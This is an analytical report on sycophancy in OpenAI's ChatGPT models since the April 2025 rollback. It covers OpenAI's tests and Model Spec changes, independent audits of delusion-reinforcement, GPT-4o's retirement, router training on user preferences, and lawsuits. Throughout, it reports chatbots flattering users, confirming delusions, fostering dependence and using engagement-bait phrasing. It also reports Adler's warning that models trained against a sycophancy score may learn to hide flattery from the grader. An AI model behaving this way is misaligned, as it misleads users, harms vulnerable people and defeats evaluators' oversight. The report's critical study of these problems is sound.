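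| Offer an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | The release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 mention none |
| Explain the known limitations of each update | Two entries in June 2025 do so, but later updates to the everyday Instant models do not |
| Let users choose a default personality | Users can pick a base style and adjust its warmth |
| Heavily weight long-term satisfaction | OpenAI has published no measure and no weight |

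OpenAI has changed its testing the most. In October 2025, it published tests of emotional reliance and of replies to people showing signs of psychosis or mania. It also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesired responses by 65% to 80%. In November, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.1 system card that both kinds of test were now part of its standard review before launch.

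It also rewrote parts of the Model Spec. According to its release notes, OpenAI added a section in October 2025 called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can override it. The August 2026 revision clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which a flattering model handles badly. However, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH, so a written rule is weak evidence that the model will follow it.

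The promise to block launches is the hardest to check, since a blocked launch would leave no release note. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected more content flags, but it had already deployed that version less than a week earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced them because Astra could carry out cyberattacks. Neither case shows that the company would hold back an otherwise safe model for flattering its users.

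Sycophancy has also become less prominent in some of the reports. The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for disallowed content, images and mental health, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test, but readers would have to take that on trust, as they did in April 2025.

### How much has sycophancy fallen?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two measurements of sycophancy. For the first, OpenAI gave its models a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad reply, then scored the replies. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 (64% lower), and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (72% lower). The card does not explain the scale, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5% of the replies were sycophantic.

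The second measurement used a random sample of replies from early A/B tests on live traffic. OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users, though it called these results preliminary. The comparison used the GPT-4o of summer 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew HH, so there was still much sycophancy to remove from the model that users got back after the rollback.

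OpenAI did this partly by using its sycophancy score as a reward signal. The April 2025 emergency patch had changed only the system prompt, which OpenAI says affects a model less than post-training does. Training on the score should work better, but it makes the score a weaker test. If the grader detects "what a brilliant plan" but misses a reply that leaves out the strongest objection, the model can learn to drop the compliment and keep the omission. The A/B test of HH had a similar weakness, because it relied on the same kind of clicks as the training.

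Adler had warned of this before GPT-5 existed. He told Fortune that a developer who tries to teach a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review on LessWrong, accepted that making GPT-4o's blatant flattery subtler was a large improvement in the short term, but argued that flattery is more dangerous when users fail to notice it. Some users also suspect that ChatGPT still flatters them in subtler ways. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to agree that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When she made the opposite claim in a new conversation, it replied, "Broadly, yes." The second claim may be better supported, and five short tests by one person are weak evidence either way.

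Tests by outsiders are more useful here, because OpenAI did not train its models on the outsiders' scores. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of GPT-4o and GPT-5, another chatbot played the user in 20-turn conversations. Two people and a language model graded every reply for faults such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and for good behaviour such as pushing back. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced fewer delusions, though it still behaved badly a substantial part of the time. The audit had 1,120 turns in all, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The language model grader was GPT-5 itself, so the human grades matter more.

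The largest independent test came from Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in August 2026. The lab simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users, many of them in a mental health crisis. Automated judges then scored 14 kinds of behaviour that the lab had defined with clinicians. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%.

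Transluce cannot have tested HH, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than a year earlier, so the thumbs signal in HH does not explain GPT-4o's high rate. Models from two other companies had rates in the same range. Chatbots of that period probably confirmed delusions because of something common to the industry, as reward from paid raters was, and the April update made an existing fault worse.

Transluce tested the models through their APIs and warned that GPT-4o may have behaved differently inside ChatGPT, with the safeguards OpenAI had there. The audit found large differences between the API and the chat interface, but Transluce found that the chat products were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help. Both findings may be right, because the two tests covered different models and the audit found that a single API endpoint could behave very differently two months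 later. Transluce also depended on the companies for some of its access and for anonymised information about real use, though it published the transcripts so others could check its judgments.

The Wall Street Journal reported further figures in October 2026, which Digital Trends summarised. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was much safer than GPT-4o. OpenAI said that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. At a 1% failure rate, a person who received 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one that broke the policies, if failures were independent.

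Most of these tests concern crises, and everyday agreement may have changed less. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reported that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. That average doesn't show how GPT-5 compared with the others.

### GPT-4o's return and retirement

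On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations of AI models, described a swift backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and human and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.

OpenAI then kept the model for about six months. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, leaving developers' access unchanged for the time being. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which could mean about 800,000 people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Free users could not choose the model, so the share was higher among those who could.

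Thousands of people protested under the hashtag #keep4o, saying that newer models lacked GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim by scoring 2,100 replies from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and concluded that the difference was not in empathy. If so, the protesters may instead have been missing GPT-4o's familiar manner or its readiness to agree. But GPT-5-mini is smaller than the models that replaced GPT-4o for paying users, and a clinical rating may not capture what the protesters meant by empathy.

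The protests show that some people preferred GPT-4o strongly enough to campaign for it, but not that using it created the preference. Someone who wanted a warm, approving chatbot in 2024 would have liked GPT-4o from the first day, stayed with it and protested when OpenAI removed it. Other people had practical reasons, such as a writing project built around its style, or were annoyed that a product they paid for had changed overnight. Showing that attachment grew through use would require knowing how the same people judged GPT-4o's manner at the start.

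Timing offers a little more evidence. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (ypyl, 2026) summarises a study of three years of r/ChatGPT posts, which found that signs of emotional dependence began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. A gradual change in attitudes towards AI would not explain why the rise began then, so the model probably contributed. However, the launch may also have brought in new users with different needs, and people who post on the forum are not typical of ChatGPT's users.

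According to the same study, at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 involved emotional engagement, far above an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%. It argued that usage frequency hides the scale of the effect. Both figures can be accurate, because people who are attached to a model are more likely to complain when it disappears. If 2% of users were attached and each was 20 times as likely as others to complain, they would write 29% of the complaints.

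OpenAI's own estimate of attachment was lower still. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week, about 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate does not identify what caused the attachment.

### The memo of December 2025

Altman sent employees a memo on 1 December 2025 declaring a "code red", as competitors, especially Google, were catching up. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed through its own sources that he wanted a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and a delay to other projects, including AI agents and advertising. It added that he had not specified which fixes should come first.

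The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman asked for "better use of user signals". Other outlets repeated this, including Futurism, which credited the Journal and added that OpenAI was doubling down on user feedback even if that made its models more sycophantic. That addition is Futurism's interpretation, and Altman may have meant something more careful.

Schechner and colleagues described the signals mainly as records of which answer people preferred when ChatGPT showed them two, the method that had shaped GPT-4o. The memo is therefore better evidence about side-by-side comparisons than about thumbs ratings. With both methods, though, people are usually judging answers written to please them, so the distinction matters less than it seems.

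OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review. This is compatible with the memo, because a company can use more of both. It is also close to what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it launched HH because users had liked it, even though experienced model designers disliked it. OpenAI did not address the more important question of which it follows when users and experts disagree.

### Signs that ratings still count

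The clearest evidence that OpenAI still trained on user preferences is in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 launched with a router that decides whether a question goes to the fast model or the slower reasoning model. OpenAI wrote that it continuously trains the router on real signals, including how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

A router can make ChatGPT more flattering without any change to the models behind it. Suppose that users approve of 70% of the fast model's replies about quarrels and only 60% of the reasoning model's, because the reasoning model pushes back more often. A router that learns from approval will send more questions about quarrels to the fast model. Measuring correctness would limit this effect on questions of fact, but nobody can measure whether a reply about a quarrel is correct. OpenAI later overrode the router for some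 sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress. OpenAI first sent them to reasoning models and, from October 2025, to an updated fast model that it said handled them just as well.

The release notes contain less direct signs. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spent on each answer because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In March, it wrote that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, which reduced caveats and unnecessary dead ends, "directly reflects user feedback". The phrase could mean OpenAI trained the model on ratings, or that staff read complaints and changed the model in response.

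Thirteen days later, OpenAI released another update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". Such phrases invite the user to send another message, and training or selecting models on engagement would be expected to produce them, but OpenAI did not say where they had come from. It had again released a model with a habit it then had to correct, although this one was minor and was handled in an ordinary update.

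OpenAI also still asks users for ratings, and according to its help page, a thumbs click may add the whole conversation to its training data. So user preferences very likely still shape ChatGPT in some way. No document since May 2025 gives their weight relative to the other rewards, or shows whether OpenAI still uses the original form of the separate thumbs signal it introduced with HH.

### What other companies do with ratings

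Meta and *CharacterFlywheel* have reported more than OpenAI has about the results of training on user ratings. Anthropic's researchers have warned against training on uncorrected thumbs ratings, but that does not show what Anthropic does with the ratings it collects on Claude.

Avoiding a heavy weight on clicks would not be enough to prevent sycophancy. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models with some external safeguards switched off, so the tests did not reproduce what ChatGPT's users would see. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's results. According to Techzine's summary of both companies' reports, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly, while Claude models were cautious about helping with misuse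 but were regularly sycophantic and sometimes confirmed delusions.

Anthropic has since published Claude's sycophancy rates by topic. In figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, a classifier found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, higher rates than for the other kinds of personal guidance Anthropic studied. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 are averages over all kinds of conversation. Most questions to ChatGPT leave little room for flattery, so sycophancy could have fallen sharply on average but much less in conversations about marriages or beliefs. A breakdown by topic would show whether that happened.

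### What do the lawsuits add?

By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, according to the Journal. One of the earliest came from the family of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who allege that ChatGPT helped him plan and carry out suicidal behaviour, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. The Journal linked at least seven suicides and two violent attacks to long conversations with ChatGPT in 2025, though some of the cases also involved other companies' models. These links do not prove that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

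HH was public for about four days, and the reported cases involve long interactions, so most of those conversations were probably with other versions of GPT-4o. If training for approval contributed to the harm, the fault would lie in how OpenAI trained GPT-4o throughout its development, and the thumbs signal added in April would be a small part of that.

OpenAI has publicly responded to the criticism by pointing to its improvements, including the 65% to 80% reduction in undesired responses and the routing of high-risk conversations to safer models. These improvements concern newer models and don't explain why GPT-4o behaved as it did. Lawsuits may reveal more, because plaintiffs in American civil cases can demand internal documents. A court could order OpenAI to produce the weights of the reward signals, the A/B results for HH and the messages in the Model Behavior team's Slack channel.

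### Is long-term satisfaction a better target?

In its first post after the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The idea addresses a flaw in thumbs ratings, which people give before they know how the advice turned out.

Satisfaction corrects for regret only if the user comes to regret something. The made-up scores below, out of 10, compare the woman whose café plan would lose money with a lonely man who asks a chatbot for company.

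| Reply | Rating at once | Rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the café owner that her price is too low | 5 | 8 |
| Praises the café owner's plan | 8 | 3 |
| Encourages the lonely man to ring his sister | 6 | 7 |
| Tells the lonely man that nobody understands him as well as the chatbot does | 8 | 9 |

Training on immediate ratings rewards the worse reply in both cases. Training on later ratings corrects the café advice but not the replies to the lonely man, who is happier than ever with a chatbot that is drawing him away from his family. People who depend on a chatbot are satisfied users by most measures. The #keep4o protesters would probably have given GPT-4o excellent long-term ratings whether it had served them well or made them dependent.

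The risk grows if the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back, which is easier than asking them. OpenAI has not said which measure it uses. In the A/B test before the April launch, users of HH were more likely to return daily, so a remedy based on return rates might have favoured the update that prompted it. Return rates would reveal that people had grown tired of a chatbot, but not that they found it hard to leave.

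Long-term satisfaction also leaves out everyone except the user. The Decoder reported that in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a quarrel. The other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the chatbot, and the user may remain content with the advice for years. Ratings also miss people who come to serious harm, since they may be unable to fill in a survey afterwards.

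A developer could limit these problems by training on satisfaction but refusing to release a model that encourages dependence. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance could serve as that check, but they mostly measure whether replies broke a policy. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, thezvi argued that this is a narrow question and saw no improvement in the scores. A pass-or-fail test can catch a chatbot that tells a man to stop seeing his friends, but it is less likely to catch one that is slightly more pleasant company than they are every evening for a year.

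Small declines can also go unnoticed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's score for emotional reliance had worsened, but not by a statistically significant amount. It is reasonable to treat one such result as noise, but several in a row could add up to a large decline, as with slow drift in ratings. OpenAI could miss this unless it also compares each new model with a much older one.
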